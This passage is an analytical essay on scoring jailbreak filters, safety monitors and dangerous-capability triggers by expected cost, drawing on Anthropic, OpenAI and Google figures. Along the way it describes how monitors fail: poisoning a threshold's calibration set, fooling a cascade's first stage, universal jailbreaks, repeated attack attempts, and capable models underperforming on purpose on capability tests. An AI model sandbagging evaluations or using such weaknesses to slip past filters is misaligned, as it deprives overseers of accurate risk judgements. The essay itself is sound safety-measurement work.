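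*SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, groups them by whether they judge single tokens (word fragments), whole sequences or whole sessions. False-alarm rates from different groups aren't comparable. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor checks an answer repeatedly as the model writes it, but they count false alarms per answer, so a safe answer that triggers any alarm counts as one false alarm.

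The number of misses depends on when a flag counts as a detection. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the split-up attacks at some point but only 17% inside this window, mostly because it flagged too early. Giving early flags no credit seems harsh, because only one of 21 sampled early flags came before any harmful content had appeared, and stopping a harmful run early prevents the harm. A flag raised after data has been stolen is worth much less. A cost function could weight early, timely and late flags separately.

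The definition of a flag can matter just as much. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own defence, which can allow a request, deny it or refer it to a person. Without the optional review by a second model, its false-alarm rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only denials did. Of roughly 1,520 benign requests, it denied 23 and referred about 155. Giving each action its own cost removes the ambiguity. If a needless referral is a tenth as bad as a needless denial, these errors are equivalent to denying 2.5% of benign requests.

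### Thresholds that stop working

A well-chosen threshold may stop working well when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds. In 10 of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

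AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these tests, because the updates shifted harmful and benign scores together and hardly changed their order. At a β of 10, the worst case would raise the false-alarm part of the normalised cost from 0.10 to 1.51, so the probe would be worse than no probe even if it caught every attack.

Running stored benign prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without any new labels. However, an attacker who can tamper with the stored prompts can exploit this method. A threshold for 1% false alarms is set just below the top 1% of scores in the stored set, so replacing 1% of a 1,000-prompt set with high-scoring harmful prompts raised the threshold into the range of their scores. The probe then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

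Default thresholds may be poor even before any update. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi ran five widely used classifiers on rewordings of 150 benign prompts from two collections designed to provoke needless refusals. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged 5% to 92% of the rewordings. Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt from the scores of its paraphrases. This brought the false alarm rate to 11–23%, but detection on a jailbreak benchmark fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers caught only 10% to 14% of the jailbreaks, about what random flagging at a similar rate would catch. The per-prompt thresholds may partly explain the low detection, so the study is stronger evidence against the default thresholds than against the classifiers themselves.

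Operators could set their own thresholds if classifiers gave accurate probabilities, but many classifiers don't. *Safety Reconstructed* measures how often a classifier is wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard ranked requests well but made many such errors. These errors matter most to operators with high cost ratios, who set very low thresholds to catch harmful requests that the classifier rates as unlikely to be harmful.

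Researchers usually summarise calibration as the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, which can mislead. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the gap ranged from 0.127 to 0.368 across models, but the model with the smallest gap missed the most harm. The model with the largest gap was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items (0.030) and badly calibrated on benign ones (0.730). An operator would learn more from the actual and minimum detection costs at a relevant β.

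### Who decides what was harmful

Every error rate so far depends on labels, which increasingly come from another AI model. Testing jailbreaks against a complete system, for instance, requires judging whether each answer was harmful. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) kept the attacks and answers fixed and changed only the automated judge. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of cases for 22 of 25 kinds of attack, and on more than half of cases for six of those kinds. Reported success rates could vary by up to 33% depending on the judge. A difference of a few percentage points between two filters means little if the labels are that unstable.

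Label errors matter most when harmful content is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how much content breaks a platform's rules, shows that the labeller's false alarms then distort the estimate far more than its misses do. These false alarms also distort a filter's measured miss rate. Filter B from the earlier example misses 20% of harmful requests and stops 0.05% of benign ones. Suppose a judge labels a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and recognises 90% of the harmful requests but wrongly calls 0.5% of the benign ones harmful.

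| | Requests the judge calls harmful | Of these, stopped by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 900 | 720 |
| Really benign | 4,995 | about 2 |
| Total | 5,895 | about 722 |

The filter misses 20% of harmful requests but appears to miss 88%. The 88% figure assumes that the judge and the filter make unrelated mistakes. If both mislabel the same innocent requests as harmful, the measured miss rate will be lower, and it could even fall below the true 20%. Anyone calculating a cost from the judge's "harmful" labels should therefore check a sample of them first.

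People can also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues counted any flag as a false alarm if the agent refused at the moment it would first have done something harmful. With most models, their action-focused monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. An operator who wants to know about users with bad intentions might count the same flags as successes.

Test cases can also reveal their labels. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that two-thirds of their test cases used one of five fixed templates, and that the template alone revealed whether a case was an attack. For the same texts, adding the template raised detection from 86% to 98% and cut false alarms from 21.2% to 3.2%. Waibl and colleagues noticed a suspiciously high detection rate of 97% for a Mistral model related to the one that had written some of the test prompts. The rate fell to 94% after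 another model paraphrased those prompts.

### Capping one error rate instead

The main rival to a cost function is to cap one error rate and minimise the other. Schirmer and colleagues do this with a statistical guarantee. They take n safe examples, measure the share that each possible threshold would flag, and choose the most sensitive threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × (share flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ cap

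The second term treats one future case as a false alarm, to allow for the limited sample. The false-alarm rate, averaged over possible samples, then stays under the cap. Even with no false alarms in the sample, meeting a cap of 1% requires at least 99 safe examples, and meeting a cap of 0.05% requires at least 1,999. A stricter version keeps the rate under the cap for all but a small, preset share of possible samples.

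This method works with any detector and needs neither a prior nor a cost. Its guarantee requires future safe traffic to resemble the sample, and a model update can break that condition by changing the scores. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not misses. With scores from Meta's Llama Guard on a set of red-team conversations, the false-alarm rate stayed under its cap, but the monitor always caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations.

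*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the share of missed attacks as the risk to control and the share of benign requests that pass as the benefit. A limit on missed attacks is harder to guarantee than a limit on blocked benign requests, because attackers try to defeat the calibration by looking for inputs unlike those in the sample, which ordinary users don't do.

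Either kind of cap implies a cost ratio. Wherever the threshold ends up, it is the cheapest one for some β, namely the likelihood ratio of a case exactly at the threshold. Dividing the odds against harm, (1 − π)/π, by that β gives the cost ratio. For the imaginary detector with an EER of 5% and bell-curve scores, the implied ratios are:

| Cap | Other error rate | β | Cost ratio if 1 case in 100 is harmful | Cost ratio if 1 case in 1,000 is harmful |
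|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% false alarms | 2.2% misses | 0.30 | 330 | 3,300 |
| At most 1% false alarms | 17% misses | 9.4 | 11 | 106 |
| At most 0.1% false alarms | 42% misses | 116 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| At most 1% misses | 17% false alarms | 0.11 | 930 | 9,400 |

Researchers often choose a false-alarm cap of 10%, 1% or 0.1% by habit, but for this detector the choice changes the implied cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm, nearly 400-fold. If one case in 100 is harmful, a 0.1% cap implies that a false alarm is slightly worse than a miss. The implied cost ratio also differs between detectors. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a 1% cap implies a ratio of about 260 for filter A and 340 for filter B, so comparing their recall at that cap holds them to slightly different standards.

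A cap is still the better choice when reviewers are scarce. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its staff can read about 1,080. The imaginary detector can fill that quota with 83 harmful conversations and 999 benign ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the company considered a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless review, minimizing the cost function would mean flagging about 5,100 conversations a day. Staff would leave roughly 4,000 of those unread, including some of the worst cases unless they read the highest scores first. A fixed cost per false alarm does not make sense here, because each extra review displaces another.

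Even then, the implied ratio is useful to whoever sets the budget. At the 1% cap the ratio is 106, so the next conversations in the queue contain about one harmful case for every 106 benign ones. A new reviewer who reads 107 conversations a day would find roughly one more harmful case a day, and the company can decide whether that justifies the reviewer's salary.

A filter that blocks requests automatically has no such quota, but a company might still cap its refusals because it has promised customers a certain rate or because its staff can't agree on a prior. It should then publish the cost ratio that the cap implies under a few plausible priors, since choosing a threshold commits it to a cost ratio even if nobody has calculated it.

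## Jailbreak filters in service and the cost ratios their settings imply

Companies that run jailbreak filters rarely state a cost ratio, but they sometimes publish refusal rates and attack results, which limit what the ratio could be. Anthropic has released detailed figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers.

### What Anthropic has published

According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, the first generation of its jailbreak filter cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. The filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

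*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic set the thresholds by searching for those that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping refusals under three limits. One limit allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor paper, compares four designs. Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack the filters and look for what the paper calls high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attack strategies that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The figures below come from the paper, with compute set to 100 for the older design.

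| Design | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities found | Queries per vulnerability | Refusals per 100,000 requests | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 73 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 38 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 36 | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 50 | 3.5 |

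The 87% drop reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The paper describes 0.38% as the earlier system's refusal rate, but it is how much the filter increased the share of conversations refused, in percentage points. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filter flags, including any that Claude would have refused anyway. At five queries per conversation, flagging 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations. The 0.38-point increase was also not statistically significant, so the true increase may have been close to zero.

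The table gives a fairer comparison, in which Anthropic's own version of the older design refused 73 requests per 100,000 and the final system refused 50, about a third fewer.

These refusal rates are upper limits on the rate of needless refusals, because some of the refused requests were harmful. The number of vulnerabilities found per query is not a miss rate, because a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one strategy, which may then work nearly every time. The table therefore doesn't contain enough information to calculate a normalised cost.

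OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts red-teamers used in attempting six tasks, which OpenAI wrote as stand-ins for creating novel biological threats. That detection rate isn't enough to calculate a cost without a false alarm rate, since a filter that blocked everything would catch 100%. Google DeepMind's probe study comes closer to providing what the calculation needs because it gives its weights for misses and false alarms.

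### The cost ratio needed to justify a filter

Running a filter makes sense only if the harm it prevents outweighs the refusals it adds. Ignoring compute, this gives a lower limit on the cost ratio of anyone who runs one.

The 2025 paper reports figures for three filters. The prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. On prompts sampled from the red-teaming campaign, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone and 0.5% of the time with the prototype added. An improved filter for the same topics let through fewer attacks than the prototype and had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. The third filter, the one with the 0.38-point increase, covered only chemical weapons.

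| Filter | Successes prevented per 100 attacks | Added refusals per 100,000 requests | Break-even cost ratio, 1 attack in 10,000 requests | Break-even cost ratio, 1 attack in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 13.5 | 44,000 | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| Improved version | at least 13.5 | 1,740 | at most 1,300 | at most 130,000 |
| Chemical weapons only | 81.6 | 380 | 47 | 4,700 |

Here, a miss is an attack that gets a harmful answer out of the whole system. The last row uses a different set of attacks. Claude's own training did much worse against them, so part of that row's advantage comes from the test.

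These limits are low for weapons that could kill thousands. Even if only one request in a million were an attack, running the chemical-weapons filter would be justified if a successful attack were worse than 4,700 needless refusals. Anthropic called the prototype's refusal rate impractically high, but that is weak evidence about its cost ratio, because the improved version was better at any ratio.

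### A trade of refusals for vulnerabilities

A choice between two working filters can reveal more about the implied cost ratio if one has fewer misses and the other has fewer false alarms. Most of the changes in Anthropic's table don't involve this trade-off. The single classifier that reads both sides of the exchange did better than the older pair on both refusals and vulnerabilities, but used 50% more compute. The cascade matched the single classifier on both measures with less than a fifth of the compute.

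The move from the cascade to the final system looks like a real trade. It added 14 refusals per 100,000 requests and lowered the vulnerability rate from 0.00878 to 0.00505 per 1,000 red-team queries, which is 0.373 fewer vulnerabilities per 100,000 such queries. If a share *a* of real traffic consists of attacks as skilled as the red-teamers', then 100,000 requests bring 14 more refusals and 0.373 × *a* fewer vulnerabilities. The trade is worthwhile if one vulnerability is worse than 37.5 / *a* refusals:

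| Share of traffic that is skilled attacks | Refusals that one vulnerability must outweigh |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 38,000 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.75 million |

Compute savings alone could explain Anthropic's choice of the final system, which used an eighth of the cascade's compute. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so the cascade would add about 8%. The saving on 100,000 requests is enough to answer about 7,000 more, or 500 for each added refusal. If Anthropic thought a needless refusal was less bad than paying for 500 answers, it would have switched even with no gain in security. The choice is therefore compatible with a cost ratio of zero, and doesn't show that Anthropic considers a serious jailbreak worse than several hundred thousand needless refusals.

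The gain in security is also uncertain. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also guarded different models. There is better evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps. The three designs that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A gap that large in favour of the three designs would arise by chance about one time in 20.

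A company could help readers estimate its cost ratio by reporting the miss rate and refusal rate of the same filter at several thresholds. Compute would hardly vary between them, and the company's choice of threshold would then give upper and lower bounds on the ratio.

### When a flag means a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes a request to a less capable model, Opus 5, when its filter fires, instead of refusing. This makes a false alarm less harmful and so raises the cost ratio. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal, a ratio of 1,000 becomes 10,000, and the Bayes threshold falls by ln 10, or about 2.3.

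According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version. Raising the threshold alone would have meant accepting more misses, but a better detector could have produced the same drop in fallbacks without a change in the cost ratio.

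Fable 5.1 gives a clearer sign of how the ratio changes. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for that model because its cyber capabilities had increased, and accepted that the filter would keep blocking some benign uses. The decision rule also supports a wider margin. If a stronger model makes each missed attack twice as harmful, β halves and the threshold should fall by ln 2, or about 0.7. Keeping the same threshold for every new model would assume that misses never get more harmful.

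*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that users should compare Fable's fallback rate, which it puts at about 5%, with having no access to Fable and getting the weaker model every time. This is the right baseline if Fable is too dangerous to release without a filter. In that case, flagging everything is the better blind policy, and a 5% false-alarm rate adds only 0.05 to the normalised cost.

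### Who gets the false alarms

A filter can wrongly block few requests on average but many from a small group. If biologists send one request in 1,000 and the filter wrongly blocks half of theirs, those blocked requests make up only 0.05% of all traffic.

*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how high the rate can be in specialist work. It tested three Claude models on screening 844 records of biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins and almost none of the benign sequences. If each refusal counts as a flag, Opus has a lower detection cost than Sonnet whenever β is above about 0.2. The test doesn't separate refusals by a filter from refusals by the model itself, but either kind would disrupt a biologist's legitimate work.

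The company can also lose customers because of false alarms. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A cost function could follow NIST's practice of averaging over groups by using separate false-alarm rates for biologists, security researchers and everyone else.

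### Cascade arithmetic

Anthropic's two-stage cascade stops a request only if both classifiers flag it. In the tandem systems that the t-DCF scores, by contrast, either detector can reject a caller. Suppose the cascade's stages have false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ and miss rates m₁ and m₂. If their errors are independent, then

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

If the two stages make independent errors, their false-alarm rates multiply and their miss rates nearly add. The table assumes a first stage with 10% false alarms and 2% misses, and a second stage with 0.1% false alarms and 5% misses.

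| | Independent errors | Errors that overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Misses | 6.9% | 5% |

If the first stage flags every benign request that the second stage would flag, it removes none of the second stage's false alarms. Overlap among misses lowers the combined miss rate slightly, because an attack that both stages miss counts only once.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the false alarms of a cascade's two stages overlap heavily. Anthropic set the thresholds of its single classifier and of the cascade's second stage so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat when run alone. On real traffic, the single classifier refused 38 requests per 100,000. The cascade's first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If the two stages' errors were independent, a second stage like the single classifier would have refused about 4 requests per 100,000,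 but the cascade refused 36. The comparison is rough, because the second stage used a newer model and some of the refused requests were harmful ones that both stages should flag.

The cascade's main benefit is therefore lower compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate its compute as the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of harmless traffic passed on. The cascade's first stage uses a third as much compute as its second and passes on 10% of harmless traffic, so the cascade needs 43% of the compute of running the second stage on everything. The final system's first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%. Dividing 43% by 5.5% gives 7.9, close to the eightfold saving Anthropic reports.

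Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than the strong classifier alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. They warn that this advantage on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers. An attack that looks harmless to the first stage never reaches the stronger second stage, so if attackers learn to fool the first stage every time, m₁ becomes 1 and the cascade misses every attack, however good the second stage is.

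The final system doesn't follow the simple formulas exactly, because it averages the probe's score with the second classifier's before deciding.

### Which part of the system refused

Researchers often credit a filter with every refusal in a test, although the model's own safety training produces some of them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by counting the fixed message that a filter returns when it blocks a request. They ran one text filter in front of two open models, with 100 harmful prompts per test:

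| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request hidden in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in service, because an attacker doesn't submit the undisguised request. But it's easy to set up by accident in some test software, which stores the disguised and undisguised requests side by side.

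The filter prevents fewer successful attacks than its detection rate suggests. In the realistic text test it blocked 28 to 30 attacks out of 100, but only 9 to 20 fewer succeeded than with the model alone. The model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway, and others would have failed for other reasons.

The value of a filter also depends on which model it protects. When requests were placed in images, 91 of one model's 100 responses were refusals with a text-only filter, compared with all 100 with a filter that could read images. The results were close because the model itself refused most of the requests; the text-only filter blocked nothing. A second model usually answered such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, 59% and 61% with two text-only filters, and 2% with the image-reading filter.

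Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading any of these attack rates without checking how often the system refuses benign requests. In another of their tests, the configuration with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of benign requests. An evaluator who wants to know what a filter contributes should therefore compare the complete system's detection cost with and without the filter.

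Some traffic in the complete system also bypasses the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting switched off Anthropic's blocking classifiers on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. If 1% of harmful requests arrive through an unfiltered route, the filter will fail to stop at least 1% of them, however accurate it is.

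### Attackers who try again

In the detection cost function, the prior and the miss rate are fixed, but both depend on how attackers respond to the filter, which is a serious objection to scoring jailbreak filters by a single miss rate. If a filter misses 4.4% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success in 16 tries and a 99% chance in 100.

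Real attacks don't follow that simple calculation either. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model. The 339 participants who answered at least one of the eight questions together spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four people got answers to all eight questions. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly any question. Finding it took far more attempts than you'd expect from a 4.4% miss rate, but once found, it presumably worked much more than 4.4% of the time.

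One way to allow for this is to test every known attack separately and use the highest miss rate. This suits filters whose attackers share what works, and it is a sensible check before release. It is a poor way to choose between filters, because one universal jailbreak puts the miss rate near 100% whether it took an afternoon or a year to find. It can also favour companies that search less, because they know of fewer attacks. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody has reported one for the final system, but its red-teamers sent only about a third as many queries.

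The operator could also update the prior whenever the traffic changes. If attacks become ten times as common, the Bayes threshold should fall by about 2.3. But the operator can't count the attacks the filter misses, and a new prior doesn't address attacks designed to get low scores.

Updating the prior works better for individual accounts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 describes closer analysis, and sometimes human review, of accounts that its cybersecurity classifiers flag often enough. If a filter flags 90% of an attacker's requests and 0.05% of an ordinary user's, a single flag multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1,800. For someone screening biological sequences with Claude Sonnet 5, a refusal multiplies the odds by only 2.2, the ratio of the model's refusal rate for toxins to its rate for benign sequences. A rule that suspends accounts after several flags could therefore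 remove many legitimate biologists. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring will probably flag some valuable uses, and it runs a separate access programme for cybersecurity professionals, which in effect gives verified users a lower prior probability of being attackers.

The most useful reply is to measure how much effort an attacker needs for each success. The cost function then becomes

cost per year = C_jailbreak × (attackers' effort per year / effort per success) + C_fa × needless refusals per year

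This is still an expected cost with stated weights, but it replaces the miss rate with a quantity that red-teaming can measure. It also gives credit to a filter that slows attackers without stopping them all. The earlier calculation for Anthropic's final system used this approach, measuring effort in queries.

OpenAI is similarly less concerned about single bypasses, because a serious cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each turn needs a separate jailbreak. Whether it does depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt has a 6.5% chance of passing and the attacker needs five successes. If failures have no consequences and the attacker can retry each step, the attack takes about 77 attempts on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If every failure forces a fresh start,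 for example because OpenAI bans the account, the attacker needs about 860,000 starts on average. Neither calculation applies to a universal jailbreak, because one discovery works for every step.

The effort needed to break a filter is hard to measure. The person who found the final system's one vulnerability reported 30 hours of work, but all the red-teamers together spent about 1,736 hours, including the time of everyone who failed. An operator worried about a few experts should give more weight to the 30 hours, because that figure comes from a skilled attacker who succeeded. Measured effort also depends on the test conditions. In the public demonstration, an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know, and Anthropic didn't update the filter during the week, although it could do so in service.

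People may also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, as Eduard Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. Fixed questions and a fixed grading standard, as in Anthropic's red-teaming, reduce such disputes but don't eliminate them.

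Successful attacks on a good filter are also rare, so estimates of their rate are very uncertain. With one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 36,000 to one in 7.8 million.

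## Dangerous-capability triggers as single decisions under uncertainty

Anthropic's red-teamers sent one filter 198,000 queries and counted its failures. But a company deciding whether a new model needs a filter has only one model to judge, and past decisions don't help much because nobody knows which were right. If the company put safeguards on an earlier model, it may never learn whether a terrorist could have used the model without them. If it released the model without safeguards and nothing happened, the model may have been harmless, or nobody dangerous may have tried it.

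Evaluators can't count a miss rate for a dangerous-capability trigger because it is a single decision. For a filter, the prior is the share of requests that are harmful, which someone could in principle measure. But a new model either can help a novice make a biological weapon or it can't, so a 5% prior that it can is a degree of belief, based on earlier models, the new model's general ability and expert opinion.

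The rule for the best decision on a single request to a filter still holds here, because it compares expected costs for one case. The company should switch safeguards on when the probability that the model has the ability is above 1 / (1 + cost ratio). With a cost ratio of 50, the cut-off is 1/51, or 1.96%. The miss cost covers only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would stop half of a harm 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio is 25 and the cut-off rises to 3.8%.

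People with different degrees of belief can still make the same decision. An expert who puts the probability at 5% and one who puts it at 0.5% would disagree about safeguards at a cost ratio of 50. At a ratio of 500, the cut-off is 0.2%, and both would switch them on.

### One test result, two decisions

Suppose the cost ratio is 50 and the evaluators start at 5%. They run a test with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of models that have the ability, and it wrongly flags 10% of models that lack it. The result is negative. To see what they should now believe, imagine 1,000 models about which they would have held the same opinion beforehand, 50 of which have the ability:

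| Real sensitivity | Capable models with a negative result | Harmless models with a negative result | Probability of the ability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 40% | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

In the first row, the probability has dropped below 1.96%, so the company should leave the safeguards off. In the second row, capable models often fail the test on purpose, which cuts its real sensitivity to 40%. The company should then switch the safeguards on, even though the test result is negative in both rows.

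The decision changes at a sensitivity of about 66%. Evaluators who only suspect deliberate underperformance can average over the two possibilities. If they think a capable model would underperform with probability q, the average sensitivity is 80% − q × 40%. A negative result is no longer reassuring enough once q passes about 36%.

Misjudging the sensitivity can do more damage than having no test. If needless safeguards cost 1 unit and a miss costs 50, the expected costs before testing are:

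| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never switch safeguards on | 2.50 |
| Always switch them on | 0.95 |
| Follow the test, real sensitivity 80% | 0.60 |
| Follow the test, real sensitivity 40% | 1.60 |

A company that mistakes the weaker test for the stronger one and follows its result does much worse than a company that runs no test and switches on the safeguards. If the first company knew the test's real sensitivity, it would switch on the safeguards regardless of the result, so it would gain nothing from running the test.

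Higher stakes make this problem much harder. At a cost ratio of 10,000 and the same 5% prior, a negative result would justify leaving the safeguards off only if the test detected more than 99.8% of capable models. To show that with 95% confidence, evaluators would need to test about 1,750 capable models and detect every one, and they will never have that many. At this ratio, a company can reasonably leave safeguards off only when the prior is tiny, as it would be for a small model that struggles with school chemistry.

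### What each company has to show

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on where a company's policy places the burden of proof. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ on this.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its capability thresholds. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Under this rule, an inconclusive result counted against the model. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about risk. For existing chemical and biological weapons, the argument must be that access to the model won't make individuals and small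 teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Two other thresholds in the same policy have very different cut-offs. The misaligned-AI threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that heavily used AI systems could commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The automated-research threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of such automation. If "determines" means "thinks it more likely than not", the cut-off is 50%, which suits a cost ratio of 1. That would be a strange ratio for a catastrophe, although the measures for this threshold, which include unprecedented levels of security, are far more expensive than a filter.

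Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on the tests. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the listed capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable. To guard against misses, it also sets alert thresholds, which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, experts analyse the model more closely, and they may conclude that it is still far from the level and adjust the alert threshold. The alert works like the doctor's option of ordering more tests. A false alarm at this stage takes up only the experts' time, so Google can set a low cut-off. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

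Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

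None of the three companies gives a probability at which safeguards become necessary, or a cost ratio from which a reader could calculate one.

### When a company can't rule it out

The clearest early case is Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed the corresponding threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model did. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to upgrade its safeguards first and, in parallel, run a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need even stronger protection.

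In a second case, in February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain the main risks from a misaligned model and how it had reduced them. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, and had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

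OpenAI has also acted before its models reached a threshold. In June 2025, as they approached the High level in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. OpenAI later said it applied the same principle in responding to the cyber abilities of models like Astra.

A "cannot rule out" rule implies a cost ratio once someone decides how small a probability counts as ruled out:

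| Highest probability that counts as ruled out | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

If a model could go without safeguards only when the probability was zero, the cost ratio would be infinite and every model would need safeguards. Anthropic released models before Opus 4 without ASL-3, so it must have accepted some small probability, but outsiders don't know which. Publishing its probability estimates for two models would narrow the range. For example, if Anthropic had put the probability at 0.5% for its last model without ASL-3 and 3% for Opus 4, its cost ratio would have to lie between about 32 and 199.

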